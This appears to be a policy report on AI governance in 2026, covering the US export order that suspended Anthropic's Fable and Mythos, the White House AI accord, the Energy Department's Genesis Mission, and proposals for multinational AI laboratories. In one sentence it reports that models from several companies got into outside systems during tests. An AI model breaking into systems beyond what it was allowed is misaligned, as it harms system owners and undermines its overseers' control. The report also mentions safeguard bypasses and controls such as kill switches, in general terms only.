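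Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that stops the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, computing power for joint research and prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards.

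### Who controlled access

| Party | Power over Fable and Mythos | What it did in June |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Require a licence, exempt chosen users, seek penalties | Blocked both models, then approved selected US organisations |
| Anthropic | Switch off any user, choose partners, change the safeguards | Shut down both models and negotiated their return |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as cloud hosts | Stop offering the models on their own platforms | Lost the models until Anthropic restored them |
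| Paying customers | Move to another model or sue | Lost access without notice |
| Allied governments | Lobby Washington or Anthropic | Lost access or the promise of it |

The cloud hosts had much less control over Fable than the owner of a machine normally has over a training run. Any host could have stopped selling Fable, but none could have kept selling it against Anthropic's wishes without breaking the order. Amazon could also influence events as a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. The report by its researchers probably did more to stop Fable than anything Amazon could have done as a host.

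Anthropic, a private company, still decided which defenders could use Mythos Preview, within limits the government had set. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos told Bloomberg that they still had the preview during the shutdown. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing but later learned it would not get access. The Next Web notes that the directive did not appear to specify which existing members could keep the preview, and that Anthropic had not explained how it was choosing.

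Customers and allied governments had no formal part in any of these decisions. The UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but because it is a foreign body, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give it access too.

### What the order could have done to published weights

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the letter would probably have come too late. The export regulations do not cover software and technology that have been made available to the public "without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination", and eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists posting on a public website as one way to do this. The exceptions, which include some encryption software and files for making guns by machine, do not mention AI models. Commerce could have changed the regulation, but people abroad would have kept the copies they had already saved.

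The wording matters for models released with conditions. An American developer that approved each user, as GPT-NL's builders do, would probably not qualify for the exemption. BLOOM's licence would be a harder case because it lets anyone redistribute the model but requires them to pass on its thirteen restrictions.

The government would have had a better chance before publication. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, because they are the technology itself. A letter could stop a company from sending unpublished weights to a customer abroad. It is less clear that a letter could stop the company from publishing them, since publication takes them outside the rules. The company could also argue that the Constitution protects publication. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that American courts have treated computer code as speech.

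The United States briefly had an export rule that specifically covered model weights. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned chips but also put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list. It controlled copies of the weights but not remote use. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download. BIS's reason was that the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models", which left room for it to change its position later.

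The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown says only that it is not being enforced. Either way, Commerce was not enforcing any rule on model weights in June 2026, which may be one reason it used a private letter.

American export law restricts published models less than closed ones, whereas China's draft slightly favours closed services. In June the United States restricted access to a hosted service but not to published models.

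### Responses in Europe, Canada and Britain

The order affected the EU almost immediately. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that it lost the offer days later. European leaders had just announced a plan to rely less on American chips, cloud services and models.

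Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty". Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, said Europe could not build on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, quotes both and says that even the most pro-technology members of the Parliament called the ban a wake-up call.

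At the G7 summit in France in mid-June, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models. CEPA, a think tank, objects that Washington could grant or remove this status whenever it liked, leaving allies to compete for it. CEPA also doubts that the restrictions work, because China has reportedly obtained access to Mythos.

The clearest Canadian response was a lawsuit that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with offices and employees in Canada, filed against the US government in an American court on 23 June. The company said its business had been harmed because its Canadian teams had lost access to Fable, and argued that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the court may never decide whether access to a model is an export. If it doesn't, the government could claim again that it is.

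Chatham House, a London institute independent of the British government, called the US government's approach volatile and said it would confuse markets without making anyone safer. It argued that keeping out foreign safety institutes and allies weakens the evidence that countries would need in a shared crisis.

The shutdown strengthened the case for models that a country can run itself. Ticino's translation service, for example, could have kept using its own copy of Apertus whatever the US government did. But neither Apertus nor EuroLLM is nearly as good as Mythos at finding software flaws, so a European security agency had no comparable model of its own.

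### US policy after the order

The government soon got a similar result from OpenAI without an export order. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, after telling the government who they were. OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards a wider release.

According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee's July hearing that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they stayed outside the process set up by the June executive order. The process is formally voluntary, but a developer that ignores it now has reason to fear a letter like the one Anthropic received. Members of both parties questioned this approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy was being made through private letters instead of rules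 that apply equally to everyone. The Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement.

The White House finished the detailed framework for these reviews in August but did not plan to publish it. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. If so, a company could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to release the text. The letter argued that Congress needs the text to write legislation and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews.

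On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
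2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The wording about hacking follows a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into outside systems during tests. The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that the measures might eventually become law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

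On 3 December officials met the companies and set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. The deadlines are short because the companies have not yet chosen an auditor, and the White House has announced no penalty for missing them.

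The accord might give the government better information than it had in June, especially if the auditors share their findings. For Meta and Nvidia, which have published the weights of major models, the checks before release matter most because the companies cannot monitor every copy afterwards. None of the four layers limits the Commerce Department's power to send another letter or gives foreign customers and governments warning if it does.

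## The Genesis Mission of the US Department of Energy

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every intellectual task. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. In his executive order, Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project, but Genesis has a different aim, and only part of it is secret.

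### How far Genesis resembles the Manhattan Project

The AGI programme is the first of the 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. They wanted AI equipment to have a "DX rating", the highest priority in the defence supply system, so that suppliers would fill the programme's orders first. The recommendation does not specify who would hold the finished model or who could use it.

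| | The commission's proposal | The Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Win a race to AGI | Double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade |
| Legal basis | A programme that Congress sets up and funds | An executive order |
| Companies' part | Multi-year government contracts | Cooperation agreements, at least one of them non-binding |
| Priority for supplies | The DX rating | None in the order |

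LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out that an executive order cannot provide new money or legal powers. Genesis therefore depends on what Congress gives the department. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in awards, and in 2026 it offered research teams another $293 million. These sums total less than a fifth of the $3.5 billion that South Korea's government proposed for its frontier programme, though they exclude the department's supercomputers and any classified spending.

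Genesis is broader and more open than the Manhattan Project, which developed one kind of weapon in secret. It had chosen 297 research projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), and the department has published a list of awards. Genesis most resembles the Manhattan Project at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains American nuclear weapons, where Genesis includes classified work.

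### Who directs the mission

The order, published as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), makes the energy secretary responsible for the programme. The president's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission.

These officials also choose the scientific problems. The order gave the secretary 60 days to propose at least 20, and the adviser could add more after consulting other agencies. The department settled on 26, from fusion energy to digitising eight decades of nuclear research. Companies and universities can propose projects on these problems, but the order gives them no vote on the list.

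The Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), directed by Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, is responsible for much of the technical work. It has one council of laboratory representatives and another through which outside executives can give their views (ModCon, 2026). ModCon mainly helps the department's own 17 laboratories work together. It is separate from the Trillion Parameter Consortium, an international network that Argonne helped to found.

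### The American Science and Security Platform

The order tells the department to build a shared platform with six parts:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing;
- AI agents and other software for planning and analysing experiments;
- simulation and design tools;
- foundation models for particular sciences;
- scientific datasets;
- robotic laboratories and production equipment.

The platform is a network rather than a single machine. Its main component, the American Science Cloud (AmSC), connects computers, instruments and data at different laboratories. Some of the hardware belongs to companies. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, leases a computer called Lux and supplies the space, power and cooling, according to GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*.

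The department was supposed to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of its problems within 270 days, by 21 August 2026. It presented the platform in a recorded video at a summit that July. FedScoop reports that some of the audience was disappointed. Jens Dilling, who directs one of the laboratories that built parts of the platform, was impressed but had never seen the platform before.

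The order describes the federal government's scientific datasets as the world's largest collection. The platform may use them along with open data, companies' private data and synthetic data from the department's computers. Existing rules on secrecy, privacy and intellectual property still apply, so although the order encourages sharing, it does not allow a laboratory to put classified test results into an open model. People outside government must be vetted before using the platform and must follow export rules.

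Much of the data also needs work before a model can learn from it. By April 2026 ModCon had given researchers access to eight catalogues containing petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). It was testing AI agents that clean the data and write descriptions of it, since a table of measurements is of little use without its units.

### How laboratories, companies and universities take part

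The first 24 organisations signed agreements with the department in 2025. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) describes three different kinds. Anthropic has a multi-year partnership to supply AI tools and expertise, Nvidia signed a memorandum of understanding, and Oracle's agreement is expressly non-binding. The fact that a company signed is therefore weak evidence of what it has promised to do.

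The department launched the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026. RTI International, a research organisation, runs it through TechWerx. The consortium connects potential partners, publicises funding calls and hosts working groups on subjects such as data standards and robotics, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). Its members do not build a model together, so it is more like a trade association than like OpenEuroLLM.

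Funding calls give universities and smaller companies a more direct way to join. The slides in the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* describe two sizes of award. A small team can receive $500,000 to $750,000 to test an idea over nine months, and a larger team can receive $6 million to $15 million over three years. The department reviews the small projects after about six months to decide which can compete for the larger awards. The NNSA handles the problems most closely tied to national security through a separate process.

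Some scientists may be paying for Genesis indirectly. Gil disputes reports that the office is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

### Three kinds of model

| | Who holds the weights | Who can use it | Who can stop its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company models tuned for the laboratories | Presumably the company, if its model is closed | Laboratory staff and approved project teams | The company or the department |
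| Classified NNSA models | Presumably the NNSA | People with security clearance and a reason for access | The NNSA |
| Open-weight science models | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone, within the licence | Nobody, for copies people have saved |

#### Company models

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* promises frontier models tuned for the department and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), but does not name the companies that supply them. Researchers can reach a range of models through a gateway on the American Science Cloud (AmSC). According to AmSC's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*, access is so far limited to teams with the smaller awards, and each team needs approval.

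A laboratory that relied on Anthropic's Fable in this way would have lost it during the export order of June 2026.

The department has some protection against this. ModCon's engineers have run Meta's Llama 3.3 on 2,048 nodes of Argonne's Aurora supercomputer, where it processed 1.4 billion tokens in 35 minutes. Argonne also offers a service that runs models for eight other laboratories, and the research behind it was meant to avoid reliance on commercial clouds (Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026)). In May, Reflection AI, a member of the Nemotron Coalition, agreed to provide models to the laboratories (Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026)). Reflection specialises in open-weight models, so the laboratories should be able to keep copies of them.

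#### Classified models

Little is publicly known about the NNSA's models. Jamison writes that the agency will focus on classified AI development, data management and advanced model capabilities. The Department of Energy's slides mention possible uses such as assessing nuclear threats and helping to design and manufacture parts of the nuclear deterrent. The department's *Infrastructure Team Fact Sheet* says the platform must work in open, restricted and classified settings, with separate protection for models and data in each.

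#### Models for science

Laboratory teams are building foundation models for single fields, such as Fusion-FM for fusion reactors that confine fuel with magnets. The department catalogues its models in a secure repository, with a "card" describing what each can do and where it fails. It has made no general promise to publish the models' weights. The case for publishing may be stronger for a fusion model than for one used in work on nuclear materials.

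The department has made that promise for the new Genesis Open Models Initiative.

### Genesis-Science-1

The Department of Energy (2026) announced the Open Models Initiative on 7 August. The initiative's first model is Genesis-Science-1, which the department is developing with the American company Arcee. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes it as "trillion-parameter-class", which would make it about two and a half times the size of Arcee's largest earlier model and twice the size of the one EUROPA plans. At about 2,000 gigabytes, it would be too large for most university departments to run, but not for a national laboratory.

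Arcee does most of the work. It obtains the computing power, prepares the data, trains the model and releases it. The laboratories supply scientific material, set realistic tasks and check the results.

The model will train in "workbenches" that reproduce the untidiness of real research. One might contain an old Fortran program, a simulation that stopped halfway, and logs with conflicting evidence about why. The model has to find the fault, repair the code, run it again and write a report that a scientist can check. It works with approved tools in an isolated environment, which records each command and change. People approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of computing time.

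Most of these controls are part of the system around the model, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without that system. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* acknowledges this and leaves each institution to design and enforce its own controls.

#### What outsiders contribute and who accepts it

On the initiative's website, the Department of Energy (2026) mainly invites contributions of scientific text, code and documentation for pretraining, and of worked examples, realistic tasks and tests for post-training. Other developers can also offer their own open-weight models if they disclose where the models came from.

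Applicants first send only a description of their material and the terms on which others may use it. Before the final selection, reviewers consider whether the material suits the science, whether the rights are clear, whether experts are available to support it and whether it will fit the software. The department governs this process, with advice from universities, laboratories and companies. Material from the laboratories must also pass the department's release review. Contributors keep ownership of what they share and get early access to test the model, but they have no vote on its design.

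In the first round, applications for pretraining data closed a week after the department's announcement, and successful applicants had two more weeks to deliver. A university that still had to clear rights with its partners would have struggled to meet those dates. The department expects new deadlines every three months, but data delivered later may be more useful for the next model than for this one.

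#### Licence and release

In July, Arcee said it would release the weights "later this year", with a technical report and public demonstrations. It is unclear whether Arcee had done so by early December. Neither Arcee nor the department named a licence when they announced the model. A permissive licence seems likely, since Arcee released an earlier model, Trinity-Large-Thinking, under Apache 2.0 (Tech and Business, *Arcee AI Releases Trinity-Large-Thinking, a 399-Billion Parameter Open Source Reasoning Model*).

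The promised release does not include the training data, some of which may belong to contributors who have not agreed to its publication. Genesis-Science-1 would therefore be an open-weight model but not a fully open one like Apertus.

### What the department gains by choosing model by model

If all of Genesis were closed, the department would find it harder to get outside help. A university has more reason to hand over years of simulation logs if it can use the finished model. Arcee gets publicity and access to unusual data in return for obtaining the computing power. But a fully open programme would have to leave out nuclear weapons data or publish models trained on it.

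Open weights also suit laboratory work, because a team may need to repeat an analysis years later with the same version of a model. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) gives this as one reason for the project, along with the freedom to adapt the model to a narrow field.

A good open American model would also have a foreign-policy benefit. It would give American institutions less reason to use Qwen or DeepSeek, and foreign laboratories could download it too. Arcee argues that American institutions have few capable open models from their own country and that banning Chinese ones would help only "at the margins".

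The department cannot withdraw a model once it is published, but it can withhold a model and publish it later. Its release review covers the material that goes into Genesis-Science-1. That may not be enough, because a model could combine information from many harmless documents into dangerous advice that none of them contains. The department would also need to test the finished model for dangerous abilities, particularly in biology and nuclear science, and be willing to delay the release. Arcee is responsible for evaluation and release, and the announcements do not make clear whether the department could overrule it.

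### What outsiders cannot check

The terms on which companies work with the laboratories matter most here. The order requires policies on who owns and can sell what the partners create, and ModCon has a team writing template agreements. Outsiders would need to see the signed versions to know whether a company may use what it learns from government data to improve its commercial products. If it may, the public is funding part of a closed model that it can use only by paying the company for access.

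Performance is also hard to judge. ModCon is building tools to look for weaknesses in each model, estimate how uncertain its answers are and help explain them. It also plans a leaderboard for scientific tasks. Scientists elsewhere can repeat such tests on Genesis-Science-1 once they have the weights. For an NNSA model, they would have to rely on the agency's own assessment, and they may not know that the model exists. An error in that model could also last longer, since fewer people could notice it.

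The department has not published a general rule for deciding which models to release. If it keeps a materials model private, outsiders cannot tell whether the reason is national security, a partner's trade secrets or a team's unwillingness to share.

The order requires the secretary to report to the president each year on the platform, its users and its scientific results. The first report was due on 24 November 2026. The order does not require the department to publish it, and creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. Congress controls the budget and can ask for classified briefings, so it is probably the only outside body able to examine the NNSA's part of the work.

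## Proposals for multinational laboratories with restricted weights

One government controls the Genesis Mission, but researchers have also proposed laboratories that several governments would control jointly. Most of these proposals would let members withhold at least some models from non-members.

Five plans cover most of the range of proposals. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes a laboratory that would be the only one in the world permitted to build advanced AI. *Building CERN for AI*, by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a European institute.

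*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Abecassis, Barry and 27 colleagues (2025) at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls for "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little computing power to stay at the frontier alone, to work together. *Airbus for AI*, by Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), calls for a state-backed company. Tan co-founded Metagov, the non-profit that runs the public chat service for Apertus.

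The fifth plan, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the organisation that set up the first global satellite network. The plan and a draft treaty appear in *An international project to develop AGI* by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

| | MAGIC | CERN for AI | Oxford Blueprint | Airbus for AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Bridge powers, with no list | Canada, Japan, South Korea, several European states and others | The US and eight allies, then others |
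| Votes | Not specified | Partly by investment | Not specified | Not specified | By equity, with 52% for the US |
| Budget | Not specified | €30–35 billion over three years | Tens of billions for infrastructure, but no total | No total; about $150,000 of chip time for a trial | Not specified |
| Legal form | Treaty | EU Joint Undertaking | Not specified | Undecided | Treaty |
| Security | One isolated site | Two tiers of secrecy | Little detail | Not specified | Encrypted weights and kill switches |
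| Who gets the weights | The laboratory, by implication | The public, licensed companies or nobody else, depending on risk | Founders decide | National bodies own their own versions | Nobody outside without a two-thirds vote |
| Who may deploy | Possibly member states, once the models are safe | Anyone, licensees or the institute, depending on risk | Founders decide | National bodies | The project, after a two-thirds vote |

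### Members and votes

MAGIC would be open to every country, because a ban on rival laboratories works only if nearly everyone observes it. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion it. Most members would enforce the ban and share the benefits, while a small group of vetted scientists did the research. The paper sets aside political feasibility. It also doesn't explain how members would vote, which is a large gap in a plan for a worldwide monopoly. *Taking control* (2023), a wider set of policy proposals that includes MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight" and would have world leaders and AI experts decide which innovations are safe enough to pursue.

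The CERN for AI proposal describes governance in more detail. Each member state would send one political representative to a board, and each representative's voting power would depend partly on how much their country had invested. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, though Petropoulos and colleagues leave the voting weights and threshold to negotiation. The European Commission might have a seat to break ties. The board would appoint the executive director and approve significant decisions about scaling up and releasing models, but would not handle daily management. Companies could advise but not vote.

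Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and take part only in lower-security work. The founders could require strategic changes, such as a new expansion policy, to win a supermajority both among themselves and among all full members, so that newcomers could not outvote them.

The Intelsat plan gives the most exact numbers. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The treaty would reserve 10 per cent for all countries in good standing and offer the remaining 23 per cent to later members, including China if it joined.

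Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If all the equity carried votes, the nine founders would have 67 per cent, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else. Nothing could pass without the United States, but it would need the support of at least five other founders to pass a major decision.

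Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that limiting other countries' real influence to a few decisions makes the project more acceptable to Washington and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. Under this plan, a country like New Zealand would have a small share of a veto and almost no say in the project's daily work.

Abecassis and colleagues want member states to oversee an appointed leadership that can act quickly. Tan and colleagues would start with four laboratories instead of twenty and avoid permanent national quotas. Neither group proposes a voting rule. Leaving the rule to the founders may make negotiations easier to start, but a government cannot tell from either plan how much control its money would buy.

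### Who receives the weights

MAGIC would affect developers everywhere, including those who publish their models. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023 that cloud companies block any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Prelude and EuroLLM-22B each used about half that amount. The larger Apertus model used nearly seven times the limit, so the Swiss universities could not have trained it under MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues would also lower the limit over time, as developers learned to build stronger models with less computing.

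Intelsat for AGI sets its limit at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher. Members could exceed it with the project's approval, if inspectors could verify that the new model was not learning to automate much of AI research. EUROPA's planned model would probably need no more than a thirtieth of the limit. Open consortia like today's could therefore continue under the plan, at least until the project changed the limit.

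Inside MAGIC, staff would work in separate groups on computers with no internet connection. They would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, face prison for revealing secrets, and agree not to do similar work after leaving. Even researchers from member countries would receive results only after vetting. Members would first get the products of specialised systems, such as medical discoveries. They might deploy general-purpose systems much later, if the laboratory could show they were safe. The proposal concedes that this much secrecy could slow safety research, and suggests a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

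Petropoulos and colleagues would choose a release policy according to what a model can do:

1. The institute would publish the weights of its early models, so that small companies could build on them.
2. If a model were too dangerous to publish, qualified companies could get the weights under a secure licence and help fund the institute in return.
3. For a model with extreme security risks, the institute would keep the weights and run the service itself.

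This resembles the Genesis Mission's model-by-model approach, but with a published plan for who would decide. The board would approve a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous abilities, although the proposal does not set those thresholds. The second stage looks the hardest to secure, because every licensee would hold a copy of the weights and a thief could steal it from one careless company. The institute also expects income from licence fees, which would give its managers a financial reason to stop publishing earlier than safety required.

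In the Intelsat plan, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder one part. Forethought mentions Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret so that a chosen number of parts can restore it but any fewer reveal nothing. With nine parts and a minimum of six, for example, three founders working together could not open the file. But this protects only a stored copy. A model normally has to run unencrypted to answer questions, so the members would still have to trust whoever operated the machines.

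Half of those machines would be in the United States, and leaders in every founding country could shut down the data centres. Forethought doubts that Washington would accept this. A milder version would let each founding country own some of the chips and destroy only those.

Airbus for AI would instead have member countries share the work of pretraining, after which a national body in each country would adapt the model, own the result and run it locally. Project Tapestry similarly separates a shared base from national derivatives. Tan and colleagues, however, use "public" to mean that the company should serve the public interest, not that everyone may download its models. They describe open source as "a mode of production, not a business model" and do not promise to publish the weights. A national body with its own copy could presumably keep running it after a dispute, but would need the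 other members to help build the next version.

Abecassis and colleagues let the founders choose licensing, a central service, open release or a mixture, and assume licensing for illustration. They argue that a group of countries with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold a model from everyone. That is plausible for the members, but less so for outsiders, who have no vote.

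### How well the historical models fit

CERN, the European physics laboratory, publishes its results, and its founding convention bars it from military work. Its member states lose little by sharing measurements of particles. A frontier model can take over paid work or help its users write malicious code, so the members of a multinational AI laboratory would have more reason not to share it. Only the first stage of the CERN for AI release policy follows CERN's practice of publishing.

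Despite its name, the proposal by Petropoulos and colleagues takes fairly little from CERN. It borrows CERN's pooled funding and different classes of membership, but not its legal form. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation, and a new one could take years to negotiate. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a Joint Undertaking under EU law, the form that EuroHPC uses, because EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. EuroHPC is a mixed precedent, though, because EU auditors found that it had only 36 staff and was struggling to recruit specialists. The institute's research programmes would follow ARPA, the American defence research agency, by giving individual directors wide freedom over projects.

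MAGIC also borrows from CERN, taking the idea of concentrating rare equipment in one place. Its model for secrecy is the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to Hausenloy and colleagues.

Airbus is a better precedent for a product that has to find customers. France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, paid for much of its development and promised to buy aircraft. France specialised in avionics and final assembly, Germany in fuselages, Britain in wings and Spain in tails. Airbus for AI would divide up pretraining, testing and deployment in a similar way.

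Tan and colleagues acknowledge important differences between Airbus and AI. Aircraft makers in the 1960s had a few large customers, many of them national airlines or armed forces, so governments could guarantee sales. An AI company needs many thousands of customers, who can switch to a rival within minutes. Aircraft designs lasted for decades, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. State support for Airbus shows that governments can sustain an expensive joint project, but not that they can keep up with a market that changes this quickly.

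#### Votes and use in Intelsat

Intelsat is the closest precedent for weighted votes. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that this gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes at first, and that its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent.

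Even so, fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 per cent of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For budgets, launches and some other matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them if the three other allies sided with the United States.

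The founders had agreed to renegotiate these terms. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and removed COMSAT, an American company, as manager of the system. Article V of the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) also required each member's share of investment to match its share of all use of the system, subject to a minimum.

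Intelsat for AGI keeps Intelsat's weighted votes and its promise to renegotiate, which would happen within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. But it ties votes to equity alone and fixes the American share at the start. If votes depended on use, as they did in Intelsat, other countries would gain influence as they adopted the technology.

Intelsat reached every inhabited continent by 1969, so a multinational project can build a valuable technology quickly. However, the United States already had the technology and had contracted for the first satellite before its partners signed. Nobody could copy a satellite by stealing a file, as they could with model weights. The Cold War also partly motivated the American offer, and governments privatised Intelsat in 2001 after that motive had gone and competition had grown.

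### Whether bridge powers could afford a frontier model

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. In October 2025, known chip clusters in the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 79,000 in the rest of the G7 combined.

Their case for pooling depends on the cost of training, which they estimate by extrapolating from past trends. The cost of running a model rises roughly in proportion to use, but countries have to pay for training before anyone can use the model. Ten countries could split the cost of training one shared model instead of each paying to train its own.

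| Estimated cost, billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These figures cover one run or one cluster and leave out most of the experiments and salaries that a laboratory pays for every year. They were also published with a warning that they are unreliable. They are still useful for checking the budget of CERN for AI, which would spend about €25 billion on data centres over three years. That would buy one leading cluster at the projected 2028 price, but not a new one each year.

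Europe already has part of the hardware. The Jupiter supercomputer in Germany has 24,000 chips, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips more capable than H100s. But other researchers and companies expect to use these chips too. EUROPA, for example, gets at most 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year.

The chips are also mostly American. The authors acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to them, so the partnership's members would depend less on American models but still need American hardware.

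It is unclear how many leading researchers a multinational laboratory could recruit. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 either work outside the United States and China or came from other countries. But this total includes people who left France or India years ago for well-paid jobs in California, and the proposal includes no estimate of how many would return.

Proponents of a multinational laboratory respond to concerns about cost by pointing to DeepSeek and Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier for less money. They would also have the laboratory focus on reliability, which banks and hospitals want and which may depend less on scale. If that worked, the partnership could be useful without matching the best American model.

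Their comparison with other strategies is less convincing. Their table gives a multinational partnership the best mark for competitiveness, sovereignty and cost. They adapted it from one in *Airbus for AI*, where Tan and colleagues mark down research consortia, including the CERN for AI proposals, because researchers have the wrong incentives to make a product. The disagreement is over a judgement about management, which a larger budget would not settle. OpenEuroLLM's slow progress in its first two years gives some support to Tan and colleagues' view.

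For now, a government could also save money by downloading a free open-weight model. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to eventually block the release of the strongest models, which would leave a government that relies on open models further behind. China's draft export rules of October 2026 would let officials block such releases, but most open releases would receive licences automatically.

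#### Existing cooperation

Some of the cooperation that a joint laboratory would need already exists. The Trillion Parameter Consortium brings together major supercomputing centres and research laboratories to develop and use very large models for science and engineering. Abecassis and colleagues cite it as an initiative with similar goals. The consortium is good evidence that the engineers can work together. Its participants are research organisations, so it is much weaker evidence that governments would give each other a vote over a strategic model.

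GENCI, which owns the supercomputer that trained BLOOM, is also working with the University of Bristol on ways to train across computing centres without moving each centre's data. This could let countries pool machines they already own, although in Tapestry's first tests the results were worse when the sites' work was merged less often.

### One project or several

MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would reduce the number of organisations building the most advanced AI, while the other three plans would each add one. Arguments for a monopoly therefore support the first two plans but count against the others, unless the new laboratory persuaded existing companies to join it.

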